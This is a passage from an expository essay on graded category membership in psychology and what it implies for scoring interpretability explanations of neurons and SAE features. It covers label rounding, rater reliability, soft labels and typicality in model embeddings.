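The predicted and observed shares correlated at 0.93 across all 482 items. Including obvious nonmembers, such as a car in the animal category, makes a high correlation easier to get, but the correlation was still 0.85 for the 324 borderline items. Among these, typicality correlated with transformed acceptance at 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish and for animals.

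Typicality tracked membership well for birds, even though the category is reputed to have a sharp boundary. On Hampton's plot, birds and nonbirds are far apart in both typicality and acceptance. Similarity alone would therefore produce a sharp boundary if few things fall between the two groups.

Thirty-six items, or 7.5% of the list, were far from the curve. Students rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical of fish than expected, given how rarely the other group accepted them as fish. Tomatoes and olives were accepted as fruit more often than their typicality predicted. Other exceptions seem to reflect quirks of the ratings. Orange juice and fever were probably rated as more typical because people associate them with fruit and disease, while unfamiliar creatures such as the hydra and the lamprey got low typicality ratings even from a population that mostly counted them as members.

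To check such explanations, Hampton asked 20 more students about the items. People had accepted an item more often than its typicality predicted if the new group found it unfamiliar or called it "only technically" a member. They had accepted it less often if the new group called it "technically not" a member or saw it as part of a member or associated with one. These variables and typicality accounted for 81% of the variance in the borderline region. For artifacts, acceptance also depended on whether the item fitted another category better, as a stove fits "appliance" better than "furniture".

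The whale is the hardest of these cases for the threshold model, because if typicality and membership both rise with the same similarity, a more typical item should never be less likely to belong. One explanation is that people apply a biological rule when they decide what is a fish. Hampton prefers the explanation that they give appearance less weight in that decision than in judging typicality. The psychologist Lance Rips objected that a model whose weights can change between tasks could fit any result. Hampton replies that the model would still have to separate members from nonmembers with a single cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes. No such cut-off can express a rule like "has exactly one of these two attributes", so categories that follow such a rule would count against the model. Hampton knew of no direct evidence that natural categories do.

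### Stored examples and hidden essences

*Exemplar theory* holds that people compare an item with individual members they remember rather than with a summary of the category. The threshold model works with similarity to either, but the two can lead to different answers. Rips and Collins described groups such as fifth-grade children and their fathers, whose heights form two clusters. People judged someone of average height, between the clusters, to be more typical of the group than someone of a common child's or father's height, yet less likely to belong to it. An exemplar model predicts the answers about belonging, since few remembered members are of average height, but not those about typicality. The participants had seen graphs of the heights, which may have led them to reason about frequencies in a way they rarely do with everyday categories.

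*Psychological essentialism* is the proposal that people think members of a category share some hidden nature, even if people don't know what it is. On this view, appearance could affect typicality without affecting membership. Rips told people about a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. They judged it more similar to an insect and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. Hampton concedes that different thresholds cannot explain this result. But the same people answered all three questions, and may have felt expected to vary their answers.

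Hampton's own stories produced different results. One described the offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of participants said that it was really a zebra, although anyone judging by an inherited essence should have said so because its parents were zebras. Some participants may have believed that the diet had changed the animal's physical nature, which would still fit essentialism.

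In a later study, Hampton let people place items in an intermediate zone and asked for their reasons. The reasons split about evenly among ignorance, ambiguous terms, and uncertainty over whether to take the category broadly or narrowly. People cited ignorance mainly for biological categories. A belief in hidden essences may thus explain some of the hesitation over plants and animals, but less of the hesitation over furniture.

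### Which quantity should activations match?

A feature whose activation tracks similarity will look graded even if the concept in its explanation is exact. Suppose the explanation is "even numbers" and the activation is 0.9 on 2, 0.4 on 34 and 0 on every odd number. We should not infer that the network treats evenness as a matter of degree, just as we should not infer this about the people in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments.

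This explanation's score depends on which target the evaluator compares the activations with. If the target is M, 2 and 34 should produce the same activation, and the lower value on 34 counts as an error. If the target is T, the lower value is correct, and a feature with equal activation on both numbers would score worse. An evaluator may also use neither target, since the phrase "even numbers" describes when the feature should be active but not how strongly. The evaluator could then leave differences among activations above zero out of the score, or explain them by something else, such as how common a number is.

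The choice of test inputs also matters. If all of them are clear birds, M is always 1 and cannot explain any variation in activation. If they also include clear nonmembers, M varies, but T and M usually rise and fall together. The two correlated at about 0.9 across the 1978 items, so a feature that tracked one would also score well against the other.

Inputs on which typicality (T) and membership (M) diverge are more informative. If a feature labelled "fish" is more active on whales than on less fish-like species that people accept as fish, it is probably tracking typicality or appearance. The comparison species should be about as familiar as whales. A lamprey would be a poor choice, since the feature might respond weakly to it only because the word is rare.

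## What happens to a feature's score when graded judgments become yes-or-no labels?

Many published scores use neither typicality nor degree of membership, because researchers reduce the raters' answers to yes or no before comparing them with the feature. They often do the same to the activations. These conversions can determine which of two features gets the better score.

### Rounding the labels and cutting the activations

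Evaluators usually label an input 1 if at least half the raters said yes and 0 otherwise, and count a feature as active only on the inputs that produce a chosen top share of its activations. Suppose ten people say whether each of six things is furniture. The numbers and the two features in this example are invented.

| | Share saying yes | Rounded label | Graded feature | All-or-nothing feature |
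|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rug | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Vase | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Spoon | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cucumber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graded feature's activations equal the raters' fractions, so it correlates 1.00 with them. Its activations and the rounded labels both average 0.5. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 1.0, and the squared deviations sum to 0.84 and 1.5, so their correlation is 1.0/√(0.84 × 1.5) = 0.89. The all-or-nothing feature gets the reverse, 0.89 with the graded labels and 1.00 with the rounded ones. Rounding the same ten people's answers therefore changes which feature an evaluator will prefer, from the graded one to the all-or-nothing one.

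Suppose the same people judge the same things again a month later, and two of them no longer call a rug furniture. The rug's fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and its rounded label changes from 1 to 0. The network hasn't changed, so the all-or-nothing feature is still active on three things, but only two of them now have the label. Its IoU drops from 1 to 0.67, and its correlation with the rounded labels drops from 1.00 to 0.71. The graded feature's correlation with the graded labels drops only to 0.98.

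It is ordinary for two answers in ten to change on a borderline item. In the 1978 Princeton study, people reversed 22% of such answers, although some of those reversals would cancel out. Recruiting new raters doesn't avoid the problem. If 60% of a population would call a rug furniture, a random panel of ten will label it 0 about 17% of the time, and a panel of three about 35% of the time. A panel of three will label the lamp 0 less than 3% of the time, because 90% of the population would call it furniture. So the labels that flip mostly belong to borderline items, and a test set with many of these items will produce unstable scores.

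The cut on the activations causes a different problem. If it keeps the top half, the two features in the table become identical, with an IoU of 1. If it keeps the top third, the graded feature counts as inactive on the rug and its IoU is 0.67. A cut can also limit the maximum score. If a concept applies to 2% of inputs and the cut keeps the top 0.5% of activations, IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even for a feature that ranks every input correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one cut that suited all neurons. Using neurons whose correct explanation they knew, they also tested how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation, which needs no cut, scored 0.88 out of 1, and IoU scored 0.81. They think IoU probably scored lower because cutting the activations discards useful information.

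How much information a yes-or-no cutoff discards depends on what the weaker activations represent. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest, so they may not be weaker examples of the same thing.

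There can still be a good reason to convert graded values to yes or no. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares yes-or-no image labels with SAE activations that the researchers deliberately convert to yes or no. They want features that use different activation strengths for different concepts to score badly, because they consider such features insufficiently separated. That goal is reasonable, but the conversion also makes it impossible to reward a feature whose strength follows the gradations of a single concept, like the graded feature in the table.

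### What more raters can and cannot fix

Even labels that nobody rounds put a limit on the score if they are unreliable. The *reliability* ρ of a set of labels is the correlation one would expect between it and a second set from equally good raters. If the raters' errors have nothing to do with the feature, then

observed correlation = √ρ × correlation with error-free labels.

If the labels have a reliability of 0.64, a feature that matches the error-free labels perfectly will have an observed correlation of only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Two noisy sets of labels that each correlate 0.8 with the error-free labels correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, and that correlation is the reliability. The network gives the same activation every time, so only the labels add noise.

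Because of this limit, a feature that scores 0.6 against these labels would be expected to score 0.75 against error-free ones. An evaluator who doesn't know how reliable the labels are can't tell whether a score of 0.6 reflects a mediocre explanation or careless raters.

Averaging the answers of more raters raises the highest possible correlation. If one rater's answers have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), by a standard formula. With a ρ of 0.3, averaging nine raters raises the reliability to 0.79 and the highest possible correlation from 0.55 to 0.89. In the Chicago study described earlier, the share of "yes" answers for each item had a reliability of 0.99, so noise in those shares would hardly limit a score.

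A very reliable average may still describe a concept that none of the raters has. This could happen in the earlier sports example, where half the raters judge by effort and half by rules, if everyone gives firm answers.

| | Effort | Rules | Average label | Rounded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hiking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Darts | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Napping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

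A feature that tracks effort exactly agrees with half the raters on every activity, but its correlation with the average label is 0.71. A feature that tracks the rules has the same correlation. A feature that is half active on both hiking and darts correlates 1.00, although every rater has a definite opinion about each activity. Rounding the average label produces "effort or rules", which is no rater's concept and correlates 0.58 with the effort feature. Adding a thousand raters would only make these averages more exact. The remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to find the groups of raters first, as Verheyen and Storms did, and then score the feature against each group's labels.

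Something similar has happened with CUB, a widely used set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A crowd worker marked each image for 312 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour. Researchers use these labels to train *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict the attributes and then infer the species from them. They normally use a processed version that keeps only 112 attributes and gives every image of a species the attributes that most of its images had. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these majority-vote labels with the original ones and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to 84% when they included only the pairs the worker had been certain about.

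Fuzzy concepts are only part of the reason. In some images the legs or tail are out of sight, but the voted label still marks them as present. In species where the sexes differ in plumage, the vote removes the less common pattern. The workers also made mistakes, and with only one worker per image, there is no way to tell how many. For scoring, the voted labels favour models that recognise the species and look up its usual attributes. Such a model could match the labels 100% of the time, while one that reported only what is visible would match them about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. When they limited each attribute's score to a small patch of the image, models trained on the voted labels used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail.

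### Which metrics notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for the metric itself. Both take a feature with its correct explanation and make some of the labels wrong. The *missing labels test* switches a random half of the positive labels to 0, as if the explanation were too specific. The *extra labels test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones to random inputs, as if the explanation were too general. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the features. They applied the tests to real neurons in image and language models, and to simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

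Five of the 18 metrics passed:

- Correlation.
- Cosine similarity, which is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first. It is sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which makes the researchers wary of relying on it.
- IoU.
- The F1-score, which combines precision and recall and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves.

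Two others gave inconclusive results and eleven failed. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, because it is computed only from inputs on which the feature is active. Precision and the pairwise score used in CoSy failed the missing labels test.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the labels match it exactly. Removing half of the positive labels creates five errors, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, too little to pass, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters especially for SAE features, which are rare by design. Even correlation fails the extra labels test if half of the test inputs come from the feature's strongest activations, as they did in OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations that had scored well in OpenAI's work.

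The tests assume that each feature has a correct concept and that its yes-or-no labels are known. This is true by construction in the simulated cases and nearly true for a classifier's output neurons, but it is less clear for "furniture". The tests also add and remove labels at random, so a chair is as likely to lose its label as a rug. The results were almost the same in a check that replaced the random extra labels with real, broader categories. But people who disagree about furniture mostly disagree about borderline items such as rugs, and neither the strict nor the lenient reading is the correct one that the tests require.

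A metric passes the tests because its score moves when labels change, but the score moves whether a label is wrong or just reflects another rater's opinion. When the rug lost its label, the all-or-nothing feature's IoU fell by a third. Its precision stayed at 1 because the feature was still active on everything that carried the label, which is also why precision fails the missing labels test. The metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend are better at catching bad explanations, but the same sensitivity makes them more exposed to disagreement among raters, so anyone who adopts them needs better labels than before.

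### Paying for better labels

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such labels affordable. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and human labels across a whole image collection, not just the images that activate the neuron most. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600, and doing this for a few thousand neurons can cost about $1 million.

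The workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, also gave wrong answers an estimated 23% of the time. Errors at this rate do much more harm to labels for rare concepts than to labels for common ones. Labels from single raters would correlate 0.54 with the truth for a concept present in half the images, 0.27 for one present in one image in twenty, and 0.04 for one present in one in a thousand. When a concept is that rare, false positives far outnumber true positives, so a perfect explanation of a rare feature could look worthless.

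Their first technique chooses which images to show. A random sample would contain few examples of a rare concept, so they first estimate the labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a phrase. They assign four fifths of the sampling weight in proportion to how much they expect each image to contribute to the correlation, and spread the remaining fifth evenly over all images in case SigLIP is wrong. To remove the selection bias, they count an image a fifth as much if this procedure makes it five times as likely to appear. They estimate that this technique cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

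The second technique combines the answers with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability that the concept is present, either 5% for every image or an estimate from SigLIP, and updates it with each rater's answer on the assumption that raters err 23% of the time. With three raters and the 5% prior, the results are:

| "Yes" answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian label |
|---|---|---|---|
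| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

When a concept is rare, two yes votes out of three aren't enough to make it likely that the concept is present, because it is more likely that two raters were careless. The technique cut the number of raters needed to about a third. With both techniques, the researchers could evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for $2,160, compared with their estimate of about $90,000 for the older approach. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

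The best of the five explanation methods, Linear Explanations from Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that it scored highest because it is the only one that tries to explain the whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use language models to write explanations did no better than simpler ones.

The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. In one network, with the same neurons, explanations and raters' answers, Linear Explanations averaged 0.12 with a majority vote and 0.245 with the Bayesian labels that used SigLIP's estimates. It came first either way, so the choice matters more for judging how good the explanations are than for ranking the methods. There is some doubt about its margin, though, because this version of the method also used SigLIP to find its explanations.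 With the 5% prior, its lead over the runner-up in that network could easily have been due to chance.

The Bayesian calculation assumes every image has a true yes-or-no label, so it counts any disagreement as error. Suppose 60% of people would call a rug furniture. With six "yes" answers out of ten, the rug's label is 0.37. With 60 out of 100, it is almost exactly 1, and with 40 out of 100 it would be almost exactly 0. As more raters are added, the labels approach those of a majority vote, which rounds at one half, and they no longer show that people are divided about rugs.

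How serious this is depends on how much of the disagreement is error. In a validation exercise with ten neurons and familiar object categories, the workers' agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers rated some of the same material and reached 0.77. Better or more careful raters can therefore remove much of the disagreement over objects like these, which the team picked partly because they were unambiguous. In the main study, with explanations of every kind, the workers' agreement was only 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other. Some of the explanations were useless, including "Undetermined Selectivity".

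### Labels that keep the disagreement

Instead of repairing yes-or-no labels, researchers can collect *soft labels*, which can take values between 0 and 1. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) did this for some of the CUB birds in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. The original workers had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the researchers first tried turning "probably" into a number. Nobody knew what the workers had meant by the word, and when the researchers used the numbers to correct a bird classifier's predicted attributes, its accuracy could depend dramatically on which number they chose.

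The CUB-S dataset contains 4,984 graded judgments collected directly from people. Each of 89 participants looked at two birds and, for 28 groups of attributes such as beak shape, selected the options that seemed plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each was. Someone might give 70% to a dagger-like beak, 30% to a pointed one and nothing to the rest. Models trained on yes-or-no labels performed poorly with these judgments, and training on uncertain labels helped only partly.

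Participants put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suspect that participants saved effort by leaving out unlikely options and rounding up likely ones. However, their answers were judged against the average of the original labels for each species, which the researchers say is not a definitive standard. If a bird's tail is hidden, a participant who is unsure about it will look badly calibrated against a label that describes the species.

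A soft label can also record uncertainty about something hidden, rather than graded membership. When a tail is hidden in a photograph, it still has a definite shape, so a participant's 0.6 means "I think it is probably this shape". A person looking straight at a rug has all the evidence they need, so 0.6 would have to mean that the rug is a borderline case. A better photograph would remove only the first kind of uncertainty. To test whether a feature follows the gradations of a concept, an evaluator should therefore use inputs on which nothing relevant is hidden.

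Among more recent papers on soft labels, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that when experts keep disagreeing about an example, the spread of their answers is the ground truth and a model should learn to reproduce it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that people's uncertainty was close to zero for most ordinary handwritten digits but much more widely spread for a set containing many ambiguous ones. The paper's agreement statistics count only the annotators who settled on one digit, so they understate the disagreement over the most contested images.

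*Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, keeps the fraction of three annotators who called each text sarcastic. They were unanimous on 83.9% of texts. But three people are too few to measure gradation. The fraction can take only four values, and if a population were evenly split over a text, three random members would still agree a quarter of the time.

Language models now produce many concept labels, and researchers usually treat these as certain too. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes this practice and proposes estimating each label's uncertainty and using it in training. A model's uncertainty may not fall on the same items as people's.

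Even a soft label can hide what raters think if each had to choose between yes and no. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study tasks where more than one answer may be reasonable, known as *rating indeterminacy*. They compare the usual forced choice with asking raters to select every reasonable answer. Their model separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the way people choose when they find both answers acceptable.

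Suppose 30% of people think only "yes" is a reasonable answer for the rug, 10% think only "no" is, and 60% think both are. If the last group chooses "yes" half the time, the rug's fraction is 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.6. If the wording or the preceding items make them choose it only one time in six, the fraction is 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4. The rounded label changes from 1 to 0, and the all-or-nothing feature loses a third of its IoU, even though nobody's opinion about the rug has changed. Asking people for every answer they find reasonable would give the same 30%, 10% and 60% both times.

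Letting raters select both answers differs from offering an "unsure" button, which did little to make people's judgments about concepts more consistent in the study by Hampton and colleagues. An unsure rater may believe there is a right answer they don't know, while a rater who selects both answers is making a judgment about the item.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how forced-choice labels affect the choice of a language model to judge whether online comments are toxic. Of five commercial models, the one that agreed best with those labels performed 34% worse than the one their own approach selected. Interpretability researchers have done little work on this so far, but *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that some ambiguity remained even in its carefully chosen validation images, and suggests that ratings that allow for indeterminacy could improve the validation.

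## Do machine features have graded structure, and does it match people's?

If a feature responds more strongly to good examples of a concept than to poor ones, just as people rate good examples as more typical, then reducing its activations to yes or no discards a real similarity between the model and people. This loses nothing important if the strength of the activations is unrelated to the concept.

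People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a language model could reproduce this order in several ways. A feature explained as "birds" might be more active on text about robins than on text about penguins. The list of numbers that the model computes for "bird" might be closer to its list for "robin" than to its list for "penguin". Or the model, when asked to rate how good an example of a bird each one is, might give robins 9 out of 10 and penguins 6. A model could do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

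### What weak activations contain

Explanations usually come from a feature's strongest activations, so researchers know less about the weak ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic made an early attempt to cover the whole range in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an SAE on a one-layer language model and found a feature for Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from the character codes. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Arabic's share was 98% for activations above 5 but only 25% when the feature was barely active.

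A character either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't, so these weak activations can't mark things that are partly Arabic the way a sink may be partly a kitchen utensil. Most of them fell on tokens that were not Arabic. Here, weaker activations indicate Arabic less reliably.

Bricken and colleagues also rated features by hand. They divided each feature's range into 11 equal intervals, and a member of the team judged how well examples from an interval fitted the explanation suggested by the whole range. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, examples from higher intervals fitted the explanations better than those from lower ones. This may be because the SAE had learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. Such a feature would respond strongly to its main concept and weakly to whatever else lies in the direction of the error.

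Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the exercise on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. For each of four features, Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's explanation at about 1,000 activations. The strongest activations all matched well, and the match became looser as activations weakened. The team chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so they may not be typical.

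One SAE feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations for the weaker activations, including flaws in the SAE and interference between features. They also consider that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept.

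Clear but atypical inputs could distinguish features that measure confidence from those that measure closeness to a central example. If a sentence is plainly about a different bridge, the model has no reason to suspect that it means the Golden Gate. A feature that measures confidence should therefore be inactive, but one that measures closeness could still respond. Even a weak response might reflect association rather than similarity, since a museum in San Francisco is associated with the bridge but does not resemble it. Association can also raise people's typicality ratings, as it probably did when they rated orange juice as a fruit.

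### Does a neuron do one thing?

Much of the recent work returns from SAEs to individual neurons. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern models can be understood without an SAE. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

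Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who describes this neuron as "the *Titanic*" will count the steam engines as errors, while someone who describes it as "the *Titanic* and its world" will not. Doubt about where a concept ends therefore affects the count of single-concept neurons as well as the labels for individual inputs.

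Cammarata's account of how these weak activations arise suggests that they differ in structure from the less typical members of a category, which they somewhat resemble. During training, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself". Each step is sensible, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". In a category organised around a prototype, every member resembles the prototype to some degree. If a neuron's range grows in small steps, the things it detects could instead be related like Wittgenstein's games, in which neighbouring cases share something but no feature is common to all. A single activation value can't show which of these structures a neuron has.

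Whether a neuron appears to represent one concept also depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that makes the token "John" more likely both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by topic, the neuron would seem to mix two unrelated concepts, although "words that precede John" describes its role quite well. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

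There is also evidence that weaker activations can belong to different concepts altogether. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a network that imitates one layer of a model using a few active features at a time. They tested how well one could tell the examples of one neuron or feature from those of others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the examples came from the whole range. They describe a neuron's broader activations as several coherent clusters, so an input that produces half the maximum activation may be a good example of a second concept rather than a mediocre example of the first.

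### Can weak activations be ignored?

If weak activations hardly affect what a model does, it would be reasonable to describe only the strong ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and these activations were also the easiest to describe precisely.

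This could still be consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect, because the cut-offs are probably very different. The top 3% of activations on a million tokens is 30,000 tokens, far more than the handful of top examples from which people usually write explanations. Most of the influence may come from activations below those few examples but still well above the middle of the range.

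The amount that can safely be removed also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 models. Among the Gemma 3 models, in which every neuron takes part on every token, the smallest had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Even the model that Goodfire tested had to keep about 18% of its active neurons once the reply counted a group that Goodfire had left untouched. In many models, then, moderately weak activations matter too. The reply did not test Cammarata's 90% figure, which it left for a separate labelling study.

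These studies measure how well a text fits an explanation, or how much an activation matters to the model. Testing whether a "bird" feature is graded the way people's concept is would require measuring its activation on robins, hawks and penguins in comparable sentences and comparing the order with typicality ratings. Researchers have done something close to this with whole internal states.

### How close is "robin" to "bird"?

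In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic psychological datasets, two by Rosch and one from McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study, which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. For each item they took the model's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word. The embedding came either from the input layer, where each token has a fixed list, or from a later layer, where the surrounding words have changed the list.

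To test whether models form the same categories as people, they sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. Their method, k-means, places each item with the nearest cluster centre and keeps adjusting the centres. They compared the clusters with the human categories by *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). If I is the information in bits that the two groupings share, E the amount expected by chance, and H the average information in each grouping, then a common form of the measure is

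AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

The AMI is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose the groupings share 3.1 bits, chance would give 0.8, and H is 5. The AMI is then (3.1 − 0.8)/(5 − 0.8), or about 0.55. Shani and colleagues found about the same score at the best layer of a typical model, while input embeddings averaged about 0.45. The highest score they single out, 0.60, came from BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters.

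An AMI of 0.55 means the models' groupings match people's substantially, but far from completely. Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark, which lists the bandaid as an atypical item of clothing and the bat as an atypical bird because psychologists asked about them under those headings. A model that groups the bandaid with medical supplies and the bat with mammals will lose points, although many people would group them the same way.

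The clustering result also bears on a proposal from cognitive science that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of a mental space. In a convex region, anything that lies between two members is also a member. K-means always produces convex regions, because it assigns each point to its nearest centre. Its agreement with human categories therefore suggests that convex regions in a model's space partly match the way people categorize. The result can't show that convex regions match better than other shapes, since k-means can't produce any others.

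Typicality was a separate test. For each item, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between its embedding u and the embedding v of the category's name:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Spearman's correlation then measured how closely the order of these similarities matched the order of people's typicality ratings. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

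The correlations were mostly below 0.2. Most *decoders*, the models trained to predict the next token (including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families), scored below 0.15 on their input embeddings. Models built mainly to represent text did better, at about 0.25 to 0.40. These included BERT (0.38), the text half of the image-and-caption model CLIP, and Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple methods that predate modern language models. Text statistics alone can therefore reproduce the human order to a modest degree. The layers that best separated the categories matched the human order even less than the input embeddings did.

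### Is closeness to the name the right test?

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them. This conclusion assumes that a model's representation of a category's name lies at the centre of the category. But that representation reflects how the word is used as well as what it refers to, and people use "bird" in different sentences from "robin". The representation of "bird" could easily be off-centre among the representations of particular birds.

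Suppose an embedding has two numbers, with robin at (3, 1), sparrow at (4, 1), penguin at (2, 2) and the word "bird" at (1, 1). The average of the three birds is (3, 1.33).

| | Cosine with "bird" | Cosine with the average bird |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Penguin | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The penguin is the most typical bird when typicality is measured by similarity to the category's name, but the least typical when it is measured by similarity to the average bird. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by the features an item shares with other members of its category, which is closer to the second measure. Comparing items with the average member, or with a direction fitted to some of the ratings and checked on the rest, might reveal an order that similarity to the name misses. It might also reveal nothing, but the correlation of 0.15 between the ratings and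 similarity to the name isn't enough to show whether such an order exists.

The choice of layer leaves a similar gap. Shani and colleagues compared typicality at the input layer and at the layer with the best clustering. In a decoder, the input layer is only a lookup table whose output the later layers process. The best clustering layer groups all birds together well, so it may be the wrong place to look for differences among them.

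Their broader claim is that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of groups C by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, and β is set to 1. A lower L counts as a better balance between compression and preserved meaning. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the formula measures distance in the model's own space, and k-means searches for groups that make exactly these distances small. Human categories did not arise that way, so they would probably lose this comparison whatever people's concepts were like. A fairer test would also measure both groupings in a space built from people's judgments of similarity.

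### Do sets of SAE features do better?

SAE features are supposed to be easier to interpret than raw embeddings, so one might expect them to be closer to human concepts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this in August 2026 with the data that Shani and colleagues had released. They put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and recorded which SAE features were active on it. If S(w) is the set of active features for the word w, the similarity of two words is

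J(w, w′) = |S(w) ∩ S(w′)| / |S(w) ∪ S(w′)|.

This is the *Jaccard similarity*, which is IoU applied to sets of features instead of sets of inputs. If "robin" and "bird" each activate 40 features and share 20 of them, J is 20/60, or 0.33.

The SAE sets recovered the human categories no better than the model's ordinary internal states did, and their best AMI was lower than that of the input embeddings. Within categories, the correlations with human typicality were scattered around zero. The ranking by SAE similarity was closer to the ranking by the model's own cosine similarity than to people's ratings.

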